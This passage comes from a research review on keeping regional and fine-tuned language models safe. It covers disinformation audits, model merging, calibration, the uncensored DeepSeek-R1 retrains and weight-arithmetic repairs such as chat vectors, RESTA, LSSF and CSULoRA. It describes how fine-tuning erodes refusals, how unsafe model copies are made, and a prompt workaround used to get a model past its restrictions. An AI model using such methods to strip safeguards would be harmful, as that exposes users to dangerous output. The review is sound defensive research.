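Lapa fell furthest behind in Russian. With structured prompts, it scored 9.5 points per question below the four-model average in English, 12 below in Ukrainian and 18.5 below in Russian. A developer who tested it only in Ukrainian would have missed the larger gap in Russian.

There is little evidence that Saiga resists disinformation better in Russian than in other languages, relative to the other models. Its lead over the average rises from 5.5 points in English to 7 in Ukrainian and 9 in Russian, but Lapa's low scores pull that average down, most of all in Russian. Against the average of the three models other than Lapa, Saiga's lead is 2.3 points in English, 3.0 in Ukrainian and 2.8 in Russian.

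Prompt format mattered about as much as the choice among Gemma, MamayLM and Saiga. In Russian, MamayLM was 8.5 points above the four-model average with structured prompts and 0.4 below it with conversational ones. Gemma moved the other way, from 1 point above the average to 6.1 above. On whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma gave the factual position 35% in the structured Russian format and 75% in the conversational one. The 35% contradicted the reasoning in the same answer, which described the evidence for the factual position as much stronger. Gemma may have attached the numbers to the wrong positions, a risk whenever a test reduces an answer to one figure.

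Agreement was greatest on extensively documented events. Even Lapa gave the factual position at least 60% on the atrocities in Bucha in every language and format. All four models gave exactly 75% on the annexation of Crimea in structured Russian prompts, which Kamińska and Klynina attribute to the volume of international legal material on Crimea. However, two of the models also produced identical text, which shared evidence doesn't explain well but an error in recording the outputs could explain.

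The researchers consider three explanations for Lapa's scores. One is that Lapa is cautious and tends to give figures near the middle. Caution could explain why a score fell towards 50%, but not why scores on six questions fell below it.

Another possible explanation is the training text. Lapa was presumably trained on Ukrainian literature, culture and everyday language, while Saiga's Russian text may have included journalism and scholarship that rebut these narratives. This is plausible, but Kamińska and Klynina infer what both collections contain without analysing them.

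The third explanation is that Lapa was trained on little Russian text and relied on what it had inherited from Gemma. But Gemma averaged 70% in the same condition, so Lapa should have scored near 70%, not 50.5%. The explanation could still hold if Lapa was built on the pretrained Gemma and the audit tested the instruction-tuned one, because the two may handle these questions differently.

Four models are too few to separate these causes. The variants differ in developer, training method and amount of data as well as in training text, and only one is Russian-oriented. Repeating each prompt five times gave identical scores, as expected when a model always picks the most probable token, so the repeats don't show how much a small change in wording would alter the result. A better test would be to train several copies of one Gemma release on different collections of text, with everything else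 held constant. The researchers also acknowledge that users rarely ask for percentages, so the scores may not predict what the models would write in an ordinary conversation.

### Merging and invented facts

The merging studies in the previous section mostly measured refusals and toxicity. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) also measured honesty, in a paper that shares the title *Mix Data or Merge Models?* with the multilingual study by Aakanksha and colleagues. Their "honesty" score covers only factual accuracy because it is based on HaluEval-Wild, a test of how often a model invents facts.

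The RESM study used DPO to train separate copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and two combinations of these. It then merged the five copies of each parent and compared the merges with single models trained on a mixture of all the data. RESM, the study's own merging rule, breaks each task vector into its main directions, reduces the influence of noisy ones and varies how many it keeps in each layer. The table gives honesty scores, where higher is better.

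| Model | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| Trained for honesty only | 54.7 | 65.2 |
| Trained for harmlessness only | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| Trained for helpfulness and harmlessness | 54.5 | 50.6 |
| Best data mixture | 55.6 | 62.1 |
| Merged by averaging | 57.8 | 60.6 |
| Merged by RESM | 58.2 | 61.5 |

With Llama, RESM raised factual accuracy 2.6 points above the best data mixture and 4.7 above the parent. Plain averaging gained nearly as much, so most of the benefit didn't depend on RESM's new rule. With Mistral, all 13 merging methods scored slightly below the parent and also below the best data mixture.

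Yang and colleagues report a larger advantage for merging when they average the relative gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For Llama, that average rose by 15.0% with the merging method RESM and by 10.2% with the best data mixture. Most of the 15.0% came from a test of over-refusal, where the score rose from 27.0 to 69.3, while the score on a test of harmful requests fell slightly. Such an average can look like a general improvement in honesty and safety when the main change is that the model refuses fewer harmless questions.

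The Mistral copy trained for helpfulness and harmlessness shows most clearly why safety scores can't substitute for honesty scores. It improved on both harmlessness tests, from 78.1 to 79.8 and from 74.7 to 86.1, but its honesty score fell by 11.6 points. A developer who tested only for harmful requests and over-refusal would have judged it better than its parent.

### The cost of restoring calibration

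Instruction and safety training tend to make a model overconfident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* measured this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researchers sorted a model's answers into groups by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averaged the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, Gemma-3-12B's error rose from 0.024 in the pretrained version to 0.533 in the instruction-tuned one. The Qwen2.5 models and the other sizes of Gemma showed the same pattern.

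The previous section covered the toxicity results for the paper's merges of instruction-tuned models back towards their pretrained versions. These merges used a coefficient λ that ran from 0 (pretrained) to 1 (instruction-tuned). The table shows four values of λ for Gemma-3-12B, merged by SLERP.

| Measure | Pretrained, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | Instruction-tuned, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 42.4% | 44.1% | 41.4% | 39.8% |
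| Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | 0.024 | 0.265 | 0.430 | 0.533 |
| Toxicity safety (ToxiGen, higher is better) | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 19.4% | 47.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

At λ = 0.5, the merge answered 44.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model, and had half the calibration error (0.265 compared with 0.533). If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, a model's average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives about 0.71 for the merge and 0.93 for the instruction-tuned model. The merge was still overconfident, but a user who relied on its confidence would have been misled less.

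This gain came with a worse toxicity score, which fell from 86.4 to 43.3. The merge also followed far fewer instructions correctly. The researchers call such merges a "sweet spot" because they improve both accuracy and calibration, but that description does not account for safety.

Even a lighter merge, at λ = 0.9, recovered only about a fifth of the calibration Gemma had lost in instruction tuning, and it removed about two-thirds of the gain in toxicity safety. The calibration result was better for Llama-3.1-8B, whose calibration error on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 0.198 to 0.074 at the same λ with no loss of accuracy. However, the toxicity tests covered only Gemma and Qwen.

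The ToxiGen score also barely moved between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, so the test may have reached a floor below which it can't distinguish models. Scores on a second safety test, WMDP, changed little at any λ, but that test measures whether a model has hazardous knowledge, not whether it will share it.

A regional merge that dilutes instruction training, like the Chichewa model that kept Google's instruction training at 40% strength, might make a model better calibrated but less safe. Developers who only need better confidence estimates can instead use temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This doesn't change the model's weights or the ranking of its answers. However, it requires questions with known answers for each task, and it can't make the answers more accurate.

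### Retraining DeepSeek-R1 to answer restricted questions

Two American companies have tried to make DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, more honest by retraining it to remove China's restrictions. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, made R1 1776, and Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April 2025. Both are full models of 671 billion weights rather than adapters, so they are weak evidence about what a small adapter would do. They are useful mainly because each company had to decide how to check the result.

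According to *R1dacted*, Perplexity identified about 300 restricted topics and trained R1 1776 on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the result as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but it reports no test of whether the new answers were true or how the model handled harmful requests. Human reviewers and AI judges checked answers to more than 1,000 sensitive questions for evasion or excessive sanitising, and the model was tested on standard mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

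Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes a broader effort that used about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public training collection. DeepSeek-R1 itself wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets. Microsoft then compared all three models on 3,300 restricted questions in 11 languages and 320 harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
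|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted questions answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers, from 0 to 4 | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Compliance with requests for misinformation | 50.0% | 64.8% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy on mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

Both variants answered nearly all the restricted questions, but only Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 became safer. R1 1776 complied with about 13 more of the 320 harmful requests than its parent did, a small rise that came largely from requests for misinformation. MAI-DS-R1 complied with less than half as many as its parent, although over half of that improvement came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The contrast suggests that a developer can remove political restrictions without weakening other refusals if the training includes safety examples. The two companies'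 other data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those examples.

Microsoft's relevance score doesn't measure truth either. Microsoft defines it as a check that an answer addresses the question, so a fluent, relevant but false answer could score 4. Microsoft also warns that the model may still invent facts and retain biases from DeepSeek-R1.

*R1dacted* compared the accuracy of R1 1776 with that of its parent, DeepSeek-R1, a comparison missing from Perplexity's card. The researchers changed the prompt to get the original DeepSeek-R1 past its restrictions, then asked two OpenAI models which answer was more accurate in each of 600 pairs. Both judges preferred the parent's answer in roughly six of ten pairs. In one case, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy.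 One judge identified both statements as false and found the parent's account more reliable.

These preferences don't measure either model's error rate, and AI judges make mistakes about obscure history. The researchers were also comparing R1 1776 with their own workaround. Still, the result suggests that DeepSeek-R1 had much of the relevant knowledge and that retraining may have added errors while removing evasions. Without the workaround, an ordinary user of DeepSeek-R1 would have received a stock passage instead of the better answer, so R1 1776 was more open than DeepSeek-R1 but possibly less accurate.

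Compressing R1 1776 can make it less open. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find topics that a smaller R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, refuses to discuss. When compressed to 8 bits per weight, the model refused ten groups of topics sensitive in China, including Taiwan and human rights. It refused none of them at full precision.

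The origin of those refusals is unclear. Rager and colleagues found strong restrictions in the 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model that this version descends from, but *R1dacted* found evasions or refusals on only 0.15% of its questions to that model. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision model, but its public service ran the compressed one, so customers received the more restricted answers until the company fixed the problem in April 2025.

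## Adding safety training back by weight arithmetic

Unlike Microsoft when it retrained DeepSeek-R1, a regional developer may not have many safety examples in its own language. But the parent model's developer has often already done safety training and published the weights from before and after it. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives a task vector, which the regional developer can add to a local model without further training.

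### The chat vector

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, proposed this method for models that start from a pretrained release. The developer first trains the pretrained model on local text, which gives the weights θ_local. The developer then subtracts the pretrained weights from those of the company's chat model and adds the result:

θ_new = θ_local + (θ_chat − θ_pretrained).

The part in brackets is the chat vector. It contains all the differences between the two releases, including conversation skills and refusals. The Chichewa merge applied the same two kinds of change at partial strength, while the chat vector method applies both in full.

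Huang, Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then trained some copies on 80,000 instruction examples, mostly written by GPT-4. They tested the models on 1,400 Chinese safety prompts, 200 in each of seven categories, and used GPT-3.5 to judge the responses.

| Model | Unsafe answers, all categories | Unsafe answers about crime |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese text, then instructions | 21.4% | 37.5% |
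| Llama 2 Chat, then Chinese text and instructions | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Chinese text, plus chat vector | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| Chinese text, then instructions, plus chat vector | 3.4% | 2.5% |

The second row shows the results of training the safety-trained model on Chinese instead. That kept much of Meta's safety training, but adding the chat vector at the end worked better. The comparison covers only one model of each kind, and no human checked the judge's labels.

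Many of the safe answers were in the wrong language. The problem was worst with Chinese-LLaMA, a publicly available Chinese model that Huang, Li and colleagues also tested.

| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Unsafe answers | Answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese text, plus full chat vector | 0.7% | 20.9% |
| Chinese text, plus half the chat vector | 16.2% | 99.9% |
| Chinese text, then instructions | 1.7% | 100% |
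| Chinese text, then instructions, plus full chat vector | 0.6% | 48.1% |
| Chinese text, then instructions, plus half the chat vector | 0.4% | 100% |

Halving the vector brought the answers back into Chinese, but it badly weakened safety in the model without instruction training. The refusal score from the earlier examples shows how this can happen. Suppose the pretrained model scores −0.5 on a harmful request and chat training adds 1.5, so the chat model scores 1.0 and refuses. If local training lowers the pretrained score to −0.8, adding the full vector raises it to 0.7, and the model still refuses. Adding half the vector raises it only to −0.05, and the model complies. The instruction-trained version of Chinese-LLaMA gave few unsafe answers even without the vector, so its safety depended less on the vector's full strength.

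The paper's safety results cover only Chinese. Huang, Li and colleagues also added chat vectors to a Korean Llama 2 model and to Breeze, a Chinese model built on Mistral 7B, but they tested those models only for helpfulness. The Korean model scored 6.08 out of 10 with the vector, compared with 4.15 for a Korean model trained on instructions.

Regional developers still combine weights in similar ways. *Soro* (2026), which built a Tajik model on Gemma 3, blended its own instruction-tuned model with Google's and compared different blends by their accuracy on Tajik benchmarks.

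### RESTA and the safety vector

A chat vector suits a local model that has never had chat training. If the variant was built on a safety-trained parent, adding the vector would apply most of that training twice. The variant needs only the safety behaviour it has lost, which a safety vector is meant to isolate.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, made a safety vector for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Subtracting Meta's pretrained release would have captured helpfulness along with safety, so they made an unsafe copy of the chat model instead. They trained it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers and subtracted its weights from the parent's:

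δ_safe = θ_parent − θ_unsafe.

Their method, RESTA, adds a share γ of this vector to a variant that has lost some of its refusals:

θ_repaired = θ_variant + γδ_safe.

They set γ to 0.5. In some runs they first used DARE to delete 30% of the changes in the variant's own task vector. The idea is that many of these changes are redundant, and removing some leaves fewer to counteract the safety vector.

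The researchers trained variants on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, and on code and mathematics. They tested the variants on CATQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The parent's compliance rate was 2.2%. The table gives averages over the five kinds of training data.

| Training method | Before repair | RESTA | RESTA with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | 33.6% | 13.2% | 12.2% |
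| All weights | 22.2% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

The safety vector did nearly all the work. DARE alone lowered the adapters' average only to 31.5%.

These figures come from the February 2024 preprint. The abstracts of the preprint and of Bhardwaj and colleagues' August 2024 conference version give different figures, with a fall from 18.6% to 5.1% for adapters and from 9.2% to 1.5% for full training. Those are averages over three other sets of harmful questions, which are a fairer test because the 100 questions used to make the vector came from CATQA. But the full-training averages contain arithmetic errors. The individual results in the preprint average 10.9% before repair and about 2% after it, so the improvement is real but the exact figures in the abstracts are not reliable.

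Bhardwaj and colleagues also translated CATQA into Vietnamese and Chinese. The next table averages the results without DARE for two adapters, one trained on Chinese instructions and one on English. The last column shows how much of the lost safety RESTA recovered.

| Test language | Parent | After adapter training | After RESTA | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2% | 34.6% | 14.3% | 63% |
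| Vietnamese | 10.2% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 60% |
| Chinese | 15.3% | 55.1% | 37.8% | 44% |

A vector made from English questions therefore helped in all three languages, but the repaired models remained much less safe than their parent. The Chinese adapter tested in Chinese, the closest match to a regional variant, still complied with 38.9% of requests after the repair. The preprint reports a larger gain in Chinese for fully trained models, but that row repeats the numbers for adapters in Vietnamese, probably because of a copying error.

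Experiments on refusal directions suggest why the benefit varies by language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) computed a direction from English prompts and added it to the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Compliance in Belarusian fell from 24% to 1%, but the direction had a limited effect on refusals in languages that the model represents less like English. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), which makes a rank-one safety edit to the weights, found that transfer between English and Arabic depended on the model.

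RESTA only slightly reduced the variants' new abilities. For example, the Chinese adapter's score on a reasoning test fell from 65.0 to 64.2. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test whether the models refused harmless requests, so some of the safety improvement could come from over-refusal.

### Keeping only part of the vector

Training a model to give harmful answers changes more than its refusals, and a safety vector includes those other changes too. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested RESTA in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* and found that it cut the mathematics score of TinyLlama, a small model, from 15.1 to 2.9, erasing almost everything the model had gained from its mathematics training.

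Their own method, subspace-oriented fusion, leaves out the safety vector and filters the variant's task vector instead:

θ_repaired = θ_parent + m ⊙ (θ_variant − θ_parent).

The mask m holds a number from 0 to 1 for each weight, where 0 restores the parent's weight and 1 keeps the variant's, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The researchers learned the mask with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so this method needs safety data and a round of training.

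They tested the mask on adapters for an uncensored 7-billion-weight version of WizardLM that they had first trained to be safe. GPT-3.5 compared each model's answers with those of the uncensored model, and a higher score meant that it judged that model's answers less harmful. On questions from CATQA, the adapters averaged 37.2 before repair, 52.1 with RESTA and 77.1 with the mask, slightly above the safety-trained parent's 76.2. On a second test, the mask raised the score from 8.4 to 33.7, still well below the parent's 52.8.

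One mask can also cover several variants. When Yi and colleagues averaged adapters for Chinese, Hindi, English and mathematics, the merged model scored 38.5 on CATQA without a mask and 82.6 with one. The mask hardly changed or slightly raised the model's scores on the Chinese, Hindi and English tasks, but lowered its mathematics score from 11.3 to 8.2.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, returned to the safety vector and kept only the part that lies along a limited set of directions. Their algorithm has five steps:

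1. Train the parent on 500 harmful requests with harmful answers, then subtract the resulting weights from the parent's to get δ_safe.
2. Run 128 harmful requests with safe refusals through the parent. For each weight matrix W, record the outputs Z = WX, where X holds the inputs, and standardise them.
3. Break Z into its main directions with a singular value decomposition, Z ≈ USVᵀ. The columns of U are the directions, and the singular values σᵢ in S give their strengths.
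4. Choose how many directions to keep. Each direction's share is pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², and its contribution to the entropy, a measure of information, is −pᵢ log pᵢ. Keep the r strongest directions, with r just large enough for their share of the total entropy to exceed a threshold η.
5. Build the projection P = UᵣUᵣᵀ from those r directions, giving extra weight to the strongest, and add the projected vector to the variant:

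θ_repaired = θ_variant + αPδ_safe.

Suppose a matrix has three directions with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their entropy contributions are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total of 0.80. The first two make up 71% of the total, so a threshold of 0.7 keeps two directions and a threshold of 0.9 keeps all three. The number of directions kept can differ for every matrix. With r = 1, the projection would keep a single direction, much like the edit Arditi and colleagues used to isolate refusal.

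The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the Llama results for an adapter that sorts questions by topic and for full training on Chinese medical conversations. "Refusals" is the share of CATQA's harmful questions that the model refused. The medical score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's answers match reference answers.

| Method | Topic accuracy | Refusals | Medical score | Refusals |
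|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 63% | 12% | 0.44 | 12% |
| Safety examples mixed into training | 64% | 15% | 0.42 | 34% |
| Lisa, which alternates task and safety training | 45% | 89% | 0.21 | 98% |
| RESTA | 25% | 62% | 0.18 | 97% |
| LSSF | 64% | 99% | 0.42 | 99% |

LSSF restored refusals with almost no loss of performance on either task. The contrast with RESTA is probably exaggerated, because Zhou and colleagues added the full safety vector, twice the strength Bhardwaj and colleagues used. RESTA also harmed Qwen much less, reducing its topic accuracy only from 68% to 63%.

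A separate experiment gives better evidence for narrowing the vector. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to resist jailbreaks, which lowered its instruction-following score from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the low-rank part of the weight change to the original model gave the same safety scores as the full training and an instruction-following score of 81.9.

The main comparison was a harsher test than benign fine-tuning because its training data included some harmful examples. LSSF also restored refusals in Qwen models with 3 billion and 14 billion weights. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and a model that refuses 99% of harmful questions may also refuse many harmless ones. They also tested safety with English questions, even after training on Chinese conversations.

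### When the addition fails

A chat or safety vector, like any merge, requires models with the same architecture and a common ancestor, so a chat vector from Gemma 3 would be useless for a Ukrainian model built on Gemma 4. The developer also needs the pretrained version, which some companies don't release. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) lists Microsoft's Phi-4 among the models available only in a chat version.

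Even with the right ancestor, a safety vector can work less well if long training on local text has moved the model's weights too far. The vector τ adds u·(τx) to the refusal score, where x is the activation that a harmful request produces. Local training changes the earlier layers and therefore x, so the same vector can add much less than it did in the chat model. Raising the coefficient could make up for this, but it would also strengthen every other change the vector makes.

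In *Extend Model Merging from Fine-Tuned to Pre-Trained Large Language Models*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) merged Qwen1.5-14B-Chat with Sailor-14B, which had undergone extensive further pretraining on Southeast Asian languages. Continued pretraining changes weights much more than ordinary fine-tuning, which usually changes each weight by less than 0.002. The best simple arithmetic merge was worse at the Southeast Asian languages than either original model, scoring 40.7 on multilingual tests, compared with 59.9 for Sailor and 53.7 for the Qwen chat model.

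Yu and colleagues blame the difficulty of setting one coefficient for two sets of weight changes that differ so much in size. Their method, WIDEN, ranks the changes within each model, so a weight counts as important if it changed a lot compared with the other weights in that model. The WIDEN merge scored 59.7 on the multilingual tests and kept nearly all of the chat model's ability to follow instructions. They did not measure safety, so it is unclear whether the merge would also preserve refusals.

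A new vocabulary causes a different problem, because a model stores one row of numbers for each token it can read and another for each token it can write. If a developer adds 10,000 Ukrainian tokens, the chat vector has no rows for them. If the developer replaces the tokenizer entirely, row 5,000 may stand for one word in the chat model and another in the local model, so adding the two rows makes no sense. Siaivo's developers are reworking their tokenizer and would face this problem.

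To deal with it in Breeze, Huang, Li and colleagues left these rows out of the addition and halved the rest of the vector. This also leaves out any changes chat training made to the special tokens that mark the start of each speaker's turn. ElChat, a method from Yamaguchi and colleagues, restores those changes. It adds the new tokens to the chat model itself and trains it on local text, changing only the token rows and the top two and bottom two layers. It then uses SLERP to merge the other weights with the original chat model's, and copies back the original rows for the special tokens.

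Yamaguchi and colleagues tested ElChat in seven languages, including Amharic, Bengali and Burmese. On translated tests of truthfulness, toxicity and implicit hate, ElChat outperformed the original chat model more consistently than the chat vector did. Those tests do not measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

### Distillation between different models

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It doesn't combine their weights, so the two can have different architectures and tokenizers.

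Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used weight arithmetic to copy safety from SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. SafeLM's developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting dangerous web pages as refusals, educational articles or safer text. SafeLM's safety survives later fine-tuning unusually well, but its general abilities are weak.

In their on-policy method, the student writes an answer, and both models give probabilities for each next token. Training then reduces the gap between the student's probabilities p and the teacher's q:

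Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum runs over the student's most likely tokens v. If the student gives "Sure" a probability of 60% after a harmful request and the teacher gives it 1%, that token alone adds about 2.5 to the loss. Training also includes ordinary instruction and safety examples to preserve the student's other abilities. When the tokenizers differ, the method compares groups of tokens that cover the same stretch of text.

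The researchers then trained each student on harmless school mathematics. The table shows average compliance with four sets of harmful requests before and after that training.

| Student | Ordinary safety training | With distillation from SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 2.6% → 14.2% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6% → 18.7% | 1.7% → 11.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% → 16.7% | 0.4% → 11.9% |

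Distillation roughly halved the damage to the 3-billion-weight Llama model and cut it by about 30% in the larger one. After the same safety training, SafeLM's rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so the students gained part of its resilience. The SmolLM2 student averaged 48.2% on general ability tests, compared with SafeLM's 27.4%.

The choice of teacher and the source of the answers both affected the student's compliance. With a teacher that had only ordinary safety training, the SmolLM2 student's compliance rose to 15.8% after the mathematics training. When the student learned from answers SafeLM had written, compliance rose to 15.5%. Shang and colleagues explain that a student trained on the teacher's answers gets no correction for the harmful openings it would write itself.

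Distillation takes more work than weight arithmetic because it needs a full training run, suitable prompts and access to the teacher's probabilities. In this study, it strengthens a model before adaptation, while RESTA and LSSF repair one afterwards. When harmful examples made up 20% or more of the later training data, the distilled SmolLM2 model was no better protected than the one with ordinary safety training.

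Shang and colleagues did not train their student models on another language or merge them with other models. If a new tokenizer prevents a developer from using a chat vector, they could still use distillation, but they would need a teacher model that can recognise harmful requests in the local language.

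## Methods that protect refusals during or after adapter training

To protect the parent model's refusals while training an adapter, a developer can add safety examples to the training data or limit how training changes the weights. After training, the developer can correct the whole update or only the layers that seem to have weakened refusals. Nearly all of these methods are meant to keep the adapter's new skill and cancel its effect on refusals, which works only if the two are at least partly separate in the weights.

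### Safety examples and training constraints

Mixing safety examples into the training data is the simplest protection. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (*You Snooze, You Lose*, 2026) trained adapters for eight professional fields on seven pretrained models. The models complied with 69.8% of harmful requests on average when trained only on data from the field, and with 1.4% when the data also included safety examples. Because the pretrained models had no existing refusals, the result shows that an adapter can learn refusals alongside a field, but not how well safety examples preserve refusals a parent already has.

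The number of safety examples in the training data matters. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 harmless Alpaca examples. The share of its answers to harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase rose from 3% to 87%. Adding ten safety examples to the data lowered that share only to 80%.

Other methods constrain the training itself. SaLoRA adds a fixed module that keeps the adapter's new features at right angles to the parent's safety features, while AlignGuard penalises drift away from the parent's alignment. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after training on the harmless Dolly dataset, gave harmful answers to 25.5% of harmful requests without protection and 8.1% with SaLoRA.

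SaLoRA did much worse in *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), where 5% of the training examples were harmful. Llama-3.2-3B still complied with 40.6% of harmful requests with SaLoRA, compared with 60.6% without protection, and Gemma-3-4B complied more often with SaLoRA than without it. AlignGuard didn't reduce compliance in either model. The two studies used different models and judges, but a constraint that is adequate for carefully checked local text could fail on scraped text that contains some harmful material.

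### Removing safety directions from the update

Projection corrects a finished adapter by removing the part of its update that points along chosen directions. Let D be the change to one weight matrix, (α/r)BA. The developer estimates a set of safety directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and makes them the columns of a matrix U. The corrected update is

D′ = (I − UUᵀ)D,

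where I is the identity matrix. UUᵀD is the part of the update that lies along the safety directions, and subtracting it leaves the part at right angles to them.

In the one-matrix example, U has a single column, the refusal direction u. Suppose the Portuguese adapter has B = −0.2u + 0.5v, where v is at right angles to u and helps the model write Portuguese. Projection removes the −0.2u term, which returns the refusal score from −0.6 to 1.0, and leaves the Portuguese term, 0.5v, unchanged.

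Projection would also remove a component of +0.2u, which makes the model more likely to refuse, so it can undo useful safety training as well as harmful changes. It restores the score exactly only if the input x is unchanged, but in a real model, adapters in earlier layers alter x, and projecting this layer's update doesn't reverse that.

### Safe LoRA's opposite convention

Hsu and colleagues' method, Safe LoRA, keeps the part of the update that lies along its chosen directions and discards the rest. It estimates those directions from the difference between an aligned model and an unaligned one, usually a company's chat release and its pretrained release:

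V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.

In each layer, the method replaces D with CD if their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, is below a threshold τ.

If V contained only the refusal direction u, Safe LoRA would keep the harmful −0.2u and discard the Portuguese component. The method therefore depends on V covering much more than refusal, as a chat vector does. Hsu and colleagues assume that the updates that damage safety are the ones that stray from the full set of changes made by chat training.

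Safe LoRA cut the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 87% to 7% in the Alpaca experiment, and the model's conversation score rose from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. Another test trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Correcting about 11% of the adapter's layers lowered the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 45% to 9% for Llama-2, while its summary score fell by less than one point. Llama-3-8B needed corrections in about 35% of its layers, and the share fell only from 21% to 10%.

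Some of the benefit may come from weakening the adapter. C scales each direction according to how much alignment training changed it, so directions that training changed little almost disappear from the update. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2 on harmful examples alone and corrected every layer, its safety and conversation scores returned almost exactly to those of the parent model. The same result would occur if the correction had cancelled most of the adapter.

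### Shrinking the update with CSULoRA

CSULoRA, published in May 2026, also corrects a finished adapter, but it shrinks suspect parts of the update instead of deleting them. A weight matrix reads inputs along some directions and writes outputs along others, so the method finds the main directions of V on both sides. It then splits the original update D₀ into four blocks: one that matches V on both sides, two that match it on one side only, and one that matches it on neither. The corrected update D is the one that minimises

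½‖D − D₀‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖D_b‖²,

where the sum covers the three blocks that don't fully match. The first term keeps D close to the trained adapter and the second penalises the suspect blocks. The solution leaves the matching block alone and divides each other block by 1 + λ_b, with

λ_b = E_b / (E_match + 0.05 E_total),

where E is the squared size of a block. Suppose that the matching block has E = 4, the two partial matches have 1 each, and the last block has 4. The denominator is 4.5, so the method keeps 82% of each partial match and 53% of the last block. If the whole update lay in the last block, λ would be 20 and less than 5% would remain.

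Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on a mix of 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 harmful ones. The table shows scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and compliance with harmful requests from AdvBench.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: instructions | Llama: compliance | Gemma-3-4B: instructions | Gemma: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
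| Parent | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| LoRA without protection | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| SaLoRA | 81.6% | 40.6% | 85.0% | 54.6% |
| AlignGuard | 81.8% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 49.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| SPLoRA | 81.2% | 52.3% | 86.8% | 50.2% |
| RESTA | 66.5% | 5.2% | 63.6% | 6.5% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

SPLoRA, from *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025), measures the distance between each layer's update and its projection, then prunes the layers where that distance is largest. Only CSULoRA brought compliance below the parent's rate in both Llama and Gemma. It kept about 60% of Llama's gain in instruction-following and all of Gemma's. Safe LoRA with τ = 0.5 restored Gemma's refusals but did nothing for Llama's, which shows that a fixed threshold can be unreliable.

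The researchers measured safety crudely, using pattern matching to detect refusal phrases without checking whether the other answers were harmful. They trained with a single random seed and did not test for over-refusal.

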